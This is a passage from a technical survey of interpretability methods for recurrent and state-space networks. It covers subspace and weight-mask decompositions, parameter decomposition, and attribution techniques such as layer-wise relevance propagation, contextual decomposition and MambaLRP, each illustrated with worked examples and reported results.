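where y_A and y_B are the correct outputs, L_task is the error on a task, and λ L_reg is a penalty that keeps Q within its family. Nothing in this formula asks block A to be useless for task B. The fourth step does favour selective blocks, though, so the search is not indifferent to the result it is looking for.

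### Scoring the separation

To score a decomposition, Saha and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls on each task when they ablate each block. The double dissociation index (DDI) is

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in performance on the task that a block is supposed to serve, and Δᶜᵒˡ is the collateral drop on the other task. The index is the smaller of the two Δˢᵉˡ values minus the larger of the two Δᶜᵒˡ values.

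A second experiment gives an example. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on a task in which dots have both a motion and a colour, and a cue says which of the two to report. These are the average accuracies with an invertible map:

| Part removed | Motion correct | Colour correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

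The intended falls are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Although the scale runs to 1, the index can only reach about 0.37 here, because each answer is a choice between two options and a network reduced to guessing would still score 50%.

For Anti and DM1, the results were:

| Division | Softplus network | Tanh network |
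|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Answers in these tasks count as correct if they are within 36 degrees of the target, so random directions would be right 20% of the time. The index therefore has a ceiling between about 0.75 and 0.8, and the rotation of the softplus network comes close to it. In the tanh network, removing the chosen units did so much collateral damage that the index was zero, and a search over all permutations raised it only to 0.08. A rotation separated the two tasks fairly well, and an invertible map did better.

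The softplus network scored slightly lower with an invertible map than with a rotation, although every rotation is an invertible map. The search over invertible maps had therefore not found the one with the highest index, so small differences between the families of maps probably mean little.

In the motion and colour networks, only general invertible maps worked, and their scores stopped improving at around 15 to 20 dimensions per block. Permutations and rotations failed at every block size Saha and colleagues tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions. So in some networks the useful directions are not perpendicular, and someone who tried only rotations would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate parts.

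Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and did the same for colour. The two directions explained 77% and 76% of the variation, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network evidently has the same information in other directions too, and the same may be true of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

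### What the choice of tasks decides

Q is learned from task labels, one pair of tasks at a time. The method can therefore show that a network has separable parts for Anti and DM1, but not that these are the right functions to look for. Saha and colleagues tested three of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven tasks. The block for Anti might not be the same if the other task were Go, and they leave divisions into more than two functions for later work.

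The two other pairs are evidence against the more basic worry that a flexible enough map could separate anything. The tasks in each pair share computations. One pair is DM1 and a version with a delay between the stimuli, and the other is DM1 and a version that shows stimuli in both channels and requires the network to ignore one. Even with the most favourable block size and bound on Q, the index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks.

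The networks could have separate parts for the functions involved and still get these near-zero scores. The delayed version needs everything that DM1 needs, plus a memory of the first stimulus. If a network had a perfectly separate memory block, removing it would harm the delayed task but not DM1. Removing any block that harmed DM1, however, would also harm the delayed task. The index takes the weaker of the two intended effects, so it would be close to zero. To find the memory block, researchers would have to define the two functions as comparing and remembering, and train Q on labels for those.

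Saha and colleagues also ran two controls on the motion and colour networks:

| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Learned from the true targets | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same amounts of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Learned from shuffled targets | 0.010 |

The control with shuffled targets is more informative because it repeats the fitting, whereas a random map is not fitted to anything. Together, the two controls make it unlikely that the separation comes from the map's flexibility alone. But the researchers did not run these controls on the networks trained on 11 tasks, so the 0.47 for the tanh network has less support than the result for motion and colour. The controls also do not show whether several quite different maps would separate the tasks equally well.

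Even a genuine double dissociation can have more than one explanation. The network receives a cue for its task at every step. Removing a block that mainly carried the cue for Anti could also harm Anti and spare DM1, because the network would lose the information about which task to perform. In the motion and colour networks, removing the axis that best predicted the cue had almost no effect. This is evidence against the cue explanation in those networks, although the cue may also lie along other directions.

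A high score also does not mean that the blocks work independently. According to Cai and colleagues, full independence would require a block-diagonal recurrent matrix, which has nonzero weights only inside square blocks. Such a matrix splits a network into several smaller networks whose states never affect each other. Researchers can build a network this way from the start. The blocks that Saha and colleagues find only have to pass an ablation test, and they may exchange information at every step. Removing the residual lowered accuracy on both motion and colour to about 72%, so both functions also depend on something outside their own blocks.

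### Masks that keep or remove each weight

The same units can serve two functions through different weights. An LSTM's gate, for example, receives the current input through one set of weights and the previous hidden state through another. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compare units to wires, which carry information while the weights compute. They therefore look for the weights that a function needs.

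One way to divide a trained network is to freeze its weights and learn which ones each function needs. Each weight gets a probability of being kept, which starts at 0.9. Mask training repeatedly draws a random set of weights to keep, runs the network on one function only, such as addition, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the network's errors. A penalty pushes every probability down, so a weight is kept only if the function needs it. After training, the weights with a probability above 0.5 are kept and the rest are removed. The weights are never scaled, because scaling could create a function that the network never had.

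Csordás and colleagues use these masks to test whether a network uses different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights when it performs the same function twice (reuse).

Csordás and colleagues tested specialisation by training networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers, so there was some specialisation. When an LSTM kept only the weights for one operation and was given a problem requiring the other, it tended to produce invalid answers. A feedforward network tended to carry out the operation it still had. Csordás and colleagues take this to suggest that the two operations are more intertwined in the LSTM.

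To test reuse, they gave networks two separate additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. An LSTM could in principle do one sum, store the answer and use the same weights for the other. It learned to add twice instead:

| Weights left in the LSTM | First sum correct | Second sum correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only those for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for the first sum | 2% | 100% |
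| Only those for the second sum | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for the second sum | 99% | 2% |

The result was much the same when they presented one pair of numbers at a time, which removed any reason to work on both sums at once. Their explanation is that reuse requires routing different inputs to the same weights without altering the data on the way, which is hard for ordinary networks to learn.

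This table shows a double dissociation between two copies of one function. A double dissociation shows that two behaviours depend on different parts, but those parts may still compute the same thing. The subspaces for Anti and DM1 may also compute the same thing.

Csordás and colleagues also studied an LSTM that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained it on all kinds of commands, then fitted a mask on a subset in which "jump" appears only by itself. The subset still contained enough information to work out every rule, but the masked network did badly on commands that combined "jump" with other words. The mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. The LSTM had apparently learned separate weights for particular combinations instead of a single rule for all of them.

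One objection to masks is that choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training. The weights kept could form a route through the network that gives the right answers but that the intact network doesn't use. The second and fourth rows of the table are therefore stronger evidence, because in them a nearly intact network fails at the sum whose weights were removed.

Training may also affect how cleanly the weights divide. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained feedforward networks on five arithmetic rules and penalised large weights. Without the penalty, the weights they selected for a rule were spread out and only partly preserved the network's performance on it. With a strong enough penalty, a much smaller set of weights performed the rule almost as well as the full network. They also found task-selective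 weights in a small transformer but did not test recurrent networks.

### Modules that can be moved to another network

In *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues (2022) wanted to take the part of a network that handles one output label, such as "verb" in a network that tags parts of speech, and use it in another network without retraining.

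For each label, one method compares every unit's typical activation on examples with the label and without it. It keeps the units whose activation differs, along with their connections, to form a module. This module classifies almost every input as having its label, so the method restores some of the parts that respond to other labels. It then converts the module's output to a yes or no for its label. In LSTMs and GRUs, the method does this for the gates as well.

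The rolled version of the method makes one set of changes to the weights and applies it at every step. The unrolled version chooses the relevant units for each step separately and keeps a modified copy of the weights for each step. Networks that produce several outputs in sequence needed the unrolled version, which fits the finding of Hintze and colleagues that information can move between units over time. However, the unrolled version no longer uses the same weights at every step, which is the property that makes the network recurrent.

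Imtiaz and colleagues tested 60 plain, LSTM and GRU networks. Recombining all of a network's modules lowered accuracy by 0.6% on average. This is a weak test of whether the modules are separate, because modules that each contained nearly the whole network would also pass. Using modules in other models is a harder test. Models built by reusing modules for new problems were 2.38% less accurate on average than models trained from scratch. When modules replaced parts of an existing model, the average loss in accuracy was 7.16%. Translation quality, measured with a separate score, did not fall in either case.

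### Splitting a weight among several components

A mask assigns each weight as a whole, but one weight may serve two functions at once. In the recurrent matrix of the two-memory network, for example, removing any of the four numbers would disturb both memories. But the matrix is also a sum of two others:

| | First component | Second component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.7, 0.2) |
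| Second row | (0.45, 0.45) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (0.2, 0.7) |

The first component reads memory a, multiplies it by 0.9 and writes it back. The second does the same for memory b, using 0.5 instead. When b is zero, removing the second component changes nothing.

Parameter decomposition tries to find components like these in a trained network. As Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, define them, the components should have four properties:

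- They add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- The needed components give the right output whichever of the others are also present.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

In practice, the methods build components from matrices like the two above, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Singular value decomposition, an older technique, also divides a matrix into such pieces, but it gives no more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and it doesn't account for the nonlinearity that follows. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces and groups weights by their effects on later computation.

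Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways. The two-memory matrix, for instance, is also the sum of a matrix with only its first row and one with only its second. The requirement to use few components rules out this division if the data include sequences that store only one memory, because on those sequences the network needs both rows but only one of the components in the table. If every sequence stored both memories, the requirement would not distinguish the two divisions. Cao and colleagues narrow the choice differently, by tying each component to a feature that it reads from or writes to the network's activity.

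Methods differ in how they decide which components an input needs. The first method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), uses gradients to estimate each component's importance, then trains the most important ones to reproduce the output without the rest. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aims for components with the same properties, but tests them by removing random amounts of those that seem unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter test, searching for the removals that would do the most damage. They applied their method to a language model with 67 million parameters and used the components to edit how it predicts words about emotions.

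No published work seems to apply parameter decomposition to a recurrent network. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the approach suits any architecture, but their own language model is a transformer, as are the three models that Cao and colleagues studied. In a recurrent network, a component may be necessary at step 3 but not at step 4, so researchers would have to decide whether to judge necessity over the whole sequence or at each step, which these experiments did not have to settle. If they judge it over the whole sequence, most components may count as necessary. If they judge it at each step, they have to account for how removing a component at one step changes the state that the same weights receive at the next.

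### Choosing a kind of part

| Kind of part | What it assumes | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Group of units | Different functions use different units | Most units have a fractional task variance near 1 or −1 |
| Subspace found by rotation | The functions use perpendicular directions, and labels exist for both | Units are mixed, and two functions are already in view |
| Subspace found by an invertible map | The functions use separate directions at any angle, and labels exist for both | Rotations fail, and there is time to repeat the fit with shuffled targets |
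| Masked weights | Each weight either serves a function or does not | The question is whether two tasks share weights |
| Module for one output label | The output labels are the functions of interest | The aim is to reuse or replace part of a network without retraining |
| Parameter components | Each input needs only a few components | The functions are unknown, and there is time to adapt a method that is untried on recurrent networks |

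## Attributing an output to earlier inputs and hidden units

The methods described so far look for roles that hold over many sequences. Attribution instead takes a single sequence and divides one output, such as the score a language network gives to "greets", into amounts credited to earlier words or hidden units. The result can show which word put a value into the state and which units carried it to the output in that sequence.

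Each hidden unit's contribution is easy to compute at the final step, because a linear readout is the sum of each unit's value times its readout weight. But the contributions depend on the choice of coordinates. In the two-memory network with a = 4, b = 2 and output u2, the output is about 1.41. In unit coordinates, all of it comes from unit 2, while in memory coordinates, a contributes 2.83 and b contributes −1.41. Both sets of contributions add up to the output, so the total doesn't determine which is better.

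Credit for earlier steps is harder to assign because it has to pass back through the recurrence.

### Gradients through time

The gradient of a late state with respect to an early one says how much a small change in the early state would alter the late one. In the plain network, write z_t = W h_(t−1) + U x_t for the vector that enters f. A small change in h_(t−1) changes z_t by W times that change, and f then scales each unit's change by its slope at that point. The Jacobian of one step is therefore

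J_t = diag(f′(z_t)) W

where diag(f′(z_t)) is a matrix with the slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of all the steps in between:

∂h_T/∂h_s = J_T J_(T−1) … J_(s+1)

With a single unit, each factor is the recurrent weight times the slope of tanh. After 100 steps, the gradient is about 0.00003 if every factor is 0.9 and about 14,000 if every factor is 1.1. With many units, each factor is a matrix, which can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if the largest singular value of the recurrent weight matrix W is below 1, the gradient must shrink exponentially. The gradient can explode only if W stretches some directions by a factor of more than 1 and the slopes stay large enough not to cancel the stretching.

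In an LSTM, the gradient along the direct path from one cell value to the next is multiplied only by the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.99 for 100 steps, 37% of the gradient along this path remains. Gradient also flows through the gates, which depend on the previous hidden state.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can badly underestimate an input's total effect. Suppose the output is tanh(x) and x is 3. The slope there is about 0.01, so multiplying it by the input credits the input with about 0.03, but setting x to zero would lower the output by 0.995.

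Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, corrects this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

credit of x_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂y/∂x_i along the line

In the tanh example, with a baseline of zero, the credit is 0.995. In general, the credits add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the actual input and on the baseline. But no sentence is an obviously neutral baseline. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) chose a row of full stops after consulting the method's creators, and numerical problems still made the scores unusable for about 6% of the reviews in one dataset. The line also passes through vectors between those of a full stop and a word, which did not occur in training.

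### Credit for closing a gate

Gates cause a different problem, because a word can change the output by altering what happens to another word's value. Suppose a cell stores 1 after the first word. The second word sets the forget gate to 0.5 and adds −0.2:

0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3

An additive account assigns 0.5 to the first word and −0.2 to the second, for a total of 0.3. But if we remove the second word, the cell keeps its full value and the result is 1, so the second word changed the result by −0.7. The additive account omits −0.5 of that change, which is the second word's effect through the gate.

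Crediting each word with the effect of removing it doesn't work either. Removing the first word leaves −0.2, so its effect is 0.5. The second word's effect is −0.7, so the two effects add up to −0.2 instead of the output, 0.3. Both effects count the halving, because it changes the output only when both words are present.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. The first word contributes 1 if added first and 0.5 if added second, an average of 0.75. The second contributes −0.2 if added first and −0.7 if added second, an average of −0.45. These credits add up to the words' combined effect of 0.3, but neither equals the effect of removing that word. Any method for gated networks needs a rule for assigning the −0.5 that comes from the words' interaction.

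### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit, which it calls relevance, backwards from the output. Bach and colleagues developed it in 2015 for networks without gates. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended it to LSTMs:

1. Run the network. Give the chosen output a relevance equal to its own value, and give the other outputs none.
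2. Where a unit z_j is a weighted sum of units z_i, divide its relevance R_j in proportion to the terms of the sum. Unit i receives R_j × z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε sign(z_j)), where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.
3. Where a function such as tanh acts on a single unit, pass the relevance through unchanged.
4. Where a gate multiplies a signal, give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.
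5. At the input, add up the relevance of all the numbers that encode a word.

In an LSTM, the relevance of a hidden value goes entirely to the cell, because the output gate gets none. The cell is a sum of kept content and new content, so its relevance divides between them. The share for kept content goes to the previous cell, while the share for new content goes through the candidate to the current word and the previous hidden state. The previous cell also receives the relevance that reaches the previous hidden state, as *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) points out. The procedure then repeats one step earlier.

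In the gate example, the method splits the final 0.3 into 0.5 for the first word and −0.2 for the second. It leaves out the effect through the gate.

Arras and colleagues argue that a gate's value still matters indirectly, because it determines how much of the signal reaches later units and therefore how much relevance is passed back. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) adds that gates are meant to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. This approach is reasonable for tracing where stored content came from, but a word whose only effect is to erase a memory receives no relevance for erasing it. The syntax unit that Lakretz and colleagues found, which seems to protect stored grammatical number through the gates, would also receive no relevance for doing so.

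Other researchers have split relevance between the gate and the signal, either equally or in proportion to their values. In the example, an equal split gives the gate 0.25. If the gate depends only on the second word, that word receives 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 in total, which is positive even though the word lowered the result by 0.7.

The method also assigns relevance to every hidden unit at every step. These amounts can't be added across steps, because the same relevance passes back through each state. In the example, the cell has a relevance of 0.3 after the second word and 0.5 after the first. Adding them would count the first word's contribution twice.

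### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues wanted credits for phrases as well as words, and a separate account of how words interact. Their method, contextual decomposition, runs forwards and splits every state into two vectors:

h_t = β_t + γ_t

Here β_t is the part due to a chosen phrase alone and γ_t is everything else, including the phrase's interactions with other words. The cell is split in the same way. At each step:

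1. Separate the inputs to each gate and to the candidate into contributions from the phrase, from other words and from the bias, the constant that most networks add inside f.
2. Write each gate and the candidate as a sum of these contributions, although sigmoid and tanh are not linear. For two contributions y1 and y2 inside a tanh, the share of y1 is ½[tanh(y1) + tanh(y1 + y2) − tanh(y2)], the average of its effects when added first and when added second.
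3. Multiply out the products in the LSTM's update. Products that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, go into β. All others go into γ.

After the last word, applying the readout weights to β gives the phrase's score. To measure an interaction, Murdoch and colleagues subtract the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase, for example the scores of "not" and "bad" from the score of "not bad".

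The gate example shows how this differs from the other rules. Suppose the forget gate would have stayed at 1 without the second word:

| Rule | First word | Second word | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 0.5 | −0.2 | none |
| Relevance propagation, equal shares | 0.25 | 0.05 | none |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | −0.45 | none |
| Contextual decomposition | 1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

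Every row sums to 0.3. Of the four methods, only contextual decomposition shows the halving as a joint effect of both words.

In practice, the contributions are harder to separate than in the example. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) warns that its measure of a word's effect is inexact because contributions interact nonlinearly, and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions adds more error. β and γ always add up to the state, but that doesn't show that the state was divided between them correctly.

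### Testing the credits

In most networks nobody knows the right credits, so Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, built a task where they do. An LSTM with a single hidden unit read a sequence containing two marked numbers and had to add them or subtract the second from the first. They trained 50 such networks for each task and correlated each number's credit with its value. In subtraction, the correlation should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second. These are the averages for subtraction:

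| Method | First number | Second number | Share of credit on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Setting each input to zero | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |
| Relevance propagation, equal shares | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| Relevance propagation, proportional shares | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |

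On addition, the first four methods all had correlations above 0.999. Subtraction is harder because the network has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition fails when gates are close to 0 or 1, where treating them as sums is inaccurate. Setting an input to zero probably fails because the networks were never trained on a sequence with only one marked number.

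They then tested the methods on film reviews, using an LSTM that sorts sentences into five levels of sentiment. From each sentence that the network classified correctly, they removed up to three of the words with the most credit, and they measured the fall in accuracy. They scaled the results so that removing random words scores 0, and choosing words by how much the probability of the correct class falls when each is set to zero scores 100. Relevance propagation with all credit to the signal scored 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient × input 66 and proportional shares 15. The method that defines 100 has an unfair advantage because it is almost the same operation as the test.

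Contextual decomposition did best in Murdoch and colleagues' tests on phrases. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. They also collected film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition reached 0.74, compared with 0.61 for gradient × input, 0.58 for leaving the phrase out and 0.33 for integrated gradients.

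These results don't contradict those of Arras and colleagues, because the tests use different criteria. Human labels describe what a phrase means by itself. Arras and colleagues object that such labels ignore the rest of the sentence, which the network can use. A network might treat "favorite" as negative after "used to be", in which case a negative score would be correct.

Relevance propagation therefore has better evidence for erasing words or predicting their effects, while contextual decomposition is more useful for measuring what a phrase contributes before its context changes that contribution. These tests all concern words, so credits for hidden units need a separate check, such as ablating the units with the most credit.

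### A default that comes from no word

Part of an output may not come from any word. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, investigated this in the Wikipedia network that contains the number units. Multiplying out an LSTM's cell update gives 15 products, and the original contextual decomposition assigns five of them to the phrase being studied. Their generalised version lets the researcher choose which products to count.

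They also counted products in which an outside word sets the gate and the phrase supplies the signal as part of the phrase's contribution. They reasoned that the verb's form depends on the subject, but when to use that information depends on the words in between. With this choice, the first word in the gate example gets 0.5 instead of 1, as in relevance propagation.

They then let the network choose between singular and plural verbs using only the subject's contribution, or only the contribution of the gates' biases and the starting state. These are the percentages of correct choices:

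| Example sentence | Whole network | Subject only | Biases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 |
| The boys greet | 100 | 100 | 32.7 |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 100 | 0 |

The biases alone nearly always favour a singular verb, while a plural verb needs evidence from a plural subject. This supports Hupkes's suggestion that the singular is the network's default. The default doesn't simply reflect frequency, because the plural verbs in the test occurred more than five times as often in the training text as the singular ones.

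The network had a similar default for "he" over "she". It preferred "he" in 84.6% of cases when a sentence mentioned two people in stereotypically female occupations, but in only 1.2% when both people were unambiguously female. In this case the default was also the more common word, with "he" nearly four times as common as "she".

The exact amounts depend on how the method treats the bias. Murdoch and colleagues had found that their method worked better when the bias always came first in the orders they averaged over. Jumelet and colleagues used every order, because always putting the bias first tends to give it more credit. When they left out all interactions with biases, the subject's contribution alone gave the correct verb in 69.7% of simple singular sentences, compared with 7.7% when the bias always came first. The singular default appeared under both choices, so that finding is more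 secure than any of these percentages.

### Networks that make attribution exact

Instead of approximating credits in an ordinary LSTM, researchers can build a network whose output is already a sum. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed the nonlinearity and gave each possible input its own recurrent matrix and bias:

h_t = W_(x_t) h_(t−1) + b_(x_t)

If the starting state is zero, three steps unroll to

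h_3 = b_(x_3) + W_(x_3) b_(x_2) + W_(x_3) W_(x_2) b_(x_1)

Each term is one input's bias multiplied by the matrices of all later inputs. Multiplying a term by the readout weights gives that input's exact contribution to the output.

Foerster and colleagues trained such a network to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. After "annual reve", the letters "reve" alone favoured "r", as in "reverse". The contribution from "annual" changed the prediction to "n", as in "revenue".

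The sum is exact, but the way it divides credit is still a convention. When a later character's matrix multiplies an earlier character's term, the effect counts towards the earlier character. In the gate example, this again gives 0.5 and −0.2.

Because these networks have no nonlinearity, the researchers could also choose any coordinates for the hidden state. They trained a 35-unit network to count two kinds of nested brackets and to report each count one step late. In suitable coordinates, one group of directions held the current counts and another held the delayed counts for the readout. An opening bracket shifted its count up by one place and left the other unchanged. Eleven of the 35 dimensions had no noticeable effect.

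With about 1.3 million parameters, the network performed about as well as an LSTM on the Wikipedia text, needing 1.58 bits per character compared with 1.59 (lower is better). It did worse on a larger and more varied set of texts, where it needed 1.36 bits and the LSTM 1.1. Using a separate matrix for every input also becomes impractical with a vocabulary of thousands of words.

NeuroView-RNN keeps the nonlinear recurrence and changes the readout. Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, feed the hidden states from all steps into one linear classifier, with separate weights for each step:

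y = V_1 ReLU(h_1) + V_2 ReLU(h_2) + … + V_T ReLU(h_T)

Each term is the exact contribution of one step's hidden state. On Adiac, a time-series dataset, the best version was 74.7% accurate, compared with 49.6% for the best ordinary network. On film reviews, it was slightly worse than an ordinary GRU, at 90.1% against 91.9%. The separate weights require sequences of equal length, so shorter reviews had to be padded with zeros.

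These contributions belong to hidden states, not inputs, so a large contribution from step 10 may come from an input at step 1. Barberan and colleagues focus mainly on the classifier's weights, but a large weight contributes nothing on a sequence where the unit it multiplies is zero.

### Short phrases inside a hidden state

An ordinary recurrent network behaves approximately like an input-switched affine network when its hidden state is small. Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, replace the update with its linear approximation around a state of zero:

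h_t ≈ g(x_t) + A(x_t) h_(t−1)

The vector g(x_t) is the state the network would reach from zero after reading the word, and the matrix A(x_t) is the Jacobian at that point. Both depend only on the current word. Unrolling gives terms of the form

A(x_t) A(x_(t−1)) … A(x_(i+1)) g(x_i)

Each term in the state depends on an unbroken run of words from x_i to x_t, called an n-gram. After "not very good", for example, the state contains one term for "good", one for "very good" and one for "not very good". In an affine network, credit given to a single early word is therefore better understood as credit for the whole n-gram that starts with it.

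Sun and Lu extracted these terms from trained networks and used the readout weights to score 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives, with and without "not". In GRUs and LSTMs, adding "not" generally reversed the sign of the score. In the equivalent model for plain networks, it did not reverse the sign for negative adjectives, perhaps because the model's matrices lack the flexibility that gates provide.

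They also trained new models that contained only the sum of n-gram terms. On Wikitext-103, a large collection of Wikipedia text, the version based on the LSTM had a perplexity of 112.6, compared with 112.4 for the LSTM (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). On the smaller Penn Treebank, the gap was wider, at 113.2 against 109.8. N-gram terms are therefore enough to achieve most of the LSTM's performance. But the new models learned their own weights, so this doesn't show that an ordinary LSTM relies on the same terms.

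Keeping only the longest n-gram was much worse on long texts. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy fell from about 89% to 50%, no better than guessing. The network's predictions evidently depend on the shorter phrases too.

### Hidden attention in state-space models

State-space models need no approximation for this step, because their state update is already linear. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unroll a Mamba layer into a weighted sum over past inputs:

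y_t = α_(t,1) x_1 + α_(t,2) x_2 + … + α_(t,t) x_t

α_(t,j) = C_t A_t A_(t−1) … A_(j+1) B_j

The weight α_(t,j) combines the write at step j, the transfer to step t and the read at step t. The weights for all pairs of steps form a table like a transformer's attention matrix, which records how much each token draws on each earlier one. Unlike attention weights, Mamba's weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. Each coordinate of the layer's input also has its own table, so a Mamba layer has far more tables than a transformer layer.

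*LongMamba* (2025) uses the same sum to measure how much each token contributes to the hidden state. It notes that every entry of A_t lies between 0 and 1, so the state continuously loses some of its old content.

Ali and colleagues tested the weights on an image classifier built from Mamba layers. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of an image's pixels in order of credit and averaged the classifier's accuracy. If the credits are good, accuracy should be low when the most credited pixels go first and high when the least credited go first:

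| Source of the credits | Most credited first | Least credited first |
|---|---|---|
| Weights averaged over layers | 17.3% | 34.0% |
| Weights multiplied through the layers | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Weights combined with gradients | 16.6% | 39.6% |

The gap between the columns shows that the weights carry information about which pixels matter. For a transformer of similar size, credits that also used gradients gave a wider gap, 15.4% against 48.1%. The comparison between models is uncertain because Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches.

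The weighted sum is not linear in the inputs, because the inputs also determine A, B and C. A token can therefore change the weights of other tokens, just as the second word in the gate example changes how much of the first remains. A whole Mamba model also has nonlinear functions and another gate around each state-space layer.

These extra effects make simple attribution add up wrongly. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from gradient × input and found three places in a Mamba block where the total credit changes on its way back. For each, they treat some quantity as a constant during the backward pass:

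| Place | Why the total changes | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU, the function x × sigmoid(x) | The gradient includes the change in the sigmoid | Treat the sigmoid as a constant |
| State-space layer | A, B and C depend on the input | Treat A, B and C as constants |
| Gate on the layer's output | The gradient counts both factors of the product | Treat half of the product as a constant |

The last problem occurs with y = x × x at x = 3. The output is 9, but the gradient is 6, so gradient × input gives 18. Treating half of the product as a constant halves the gradient, so gradient × input gives 9. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues could have treated one factor as a constant instead, as they did for SiLU, but halving the gradient performed better in tests.

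With these corrections, the credits for a language model and an image model added up to nearly the model's output, apart from amounts lost to biases. The totals from plain gradient × input were often far off. Matching the output is a weak test, since a method that gave all the credit to the first word would also pass, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that their method outperforms gradient-based and attention-based alternatives on several models and datasets.

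Like the LSTM rule, the correction to the state-space layer gives gates no relevance. MambaLRP therefore assigns no relevance to a token whose only effect is to make the state forget earlier inputs. To measure that effect, a researcher has to change the token or its multiplier A_t and run the model again.

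## Replacing the hidden state with a symbolic description

Attribution divides one output into contributions but doesn't identify what the hidden state contains. Researchers can instead try to describe the entire state in symbols, for example as "C in first place, A in second place". To test the description, they compute a vector from it alone, substitute that vector for the real hidden state and let the network continue. If the outputs stay correct, the description covers everything the network needed from that state.

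This test is harder to pass than a probing test, because a probe may read a variable that takes up a small part of the state, whereas the replacement has to supply everything the later steps use.

### Fillers and structural roles

A description of a list has to record the order of the letters as well as their identity. If each letter had one vector and the state were the sum of those vectors, CA and AC would give the same state. Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, avoid this by pairing each element, called a filler, with a structural role. A structural role is a position in a symbolic structure, such as "first letter" or "subject". The vector for the whole structure is

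W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here f_i is the vector for a filler and r_i the vector for its structural role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, so each pair gets its own table of numbers. The formula adds up the tables, and then W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. (This W is part of the description, not the network's recurrent weights.)

For two-letter lists, let the fillers be single numbers, A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the structural roles be first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). Then the sums are

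CA: 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

AC: 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

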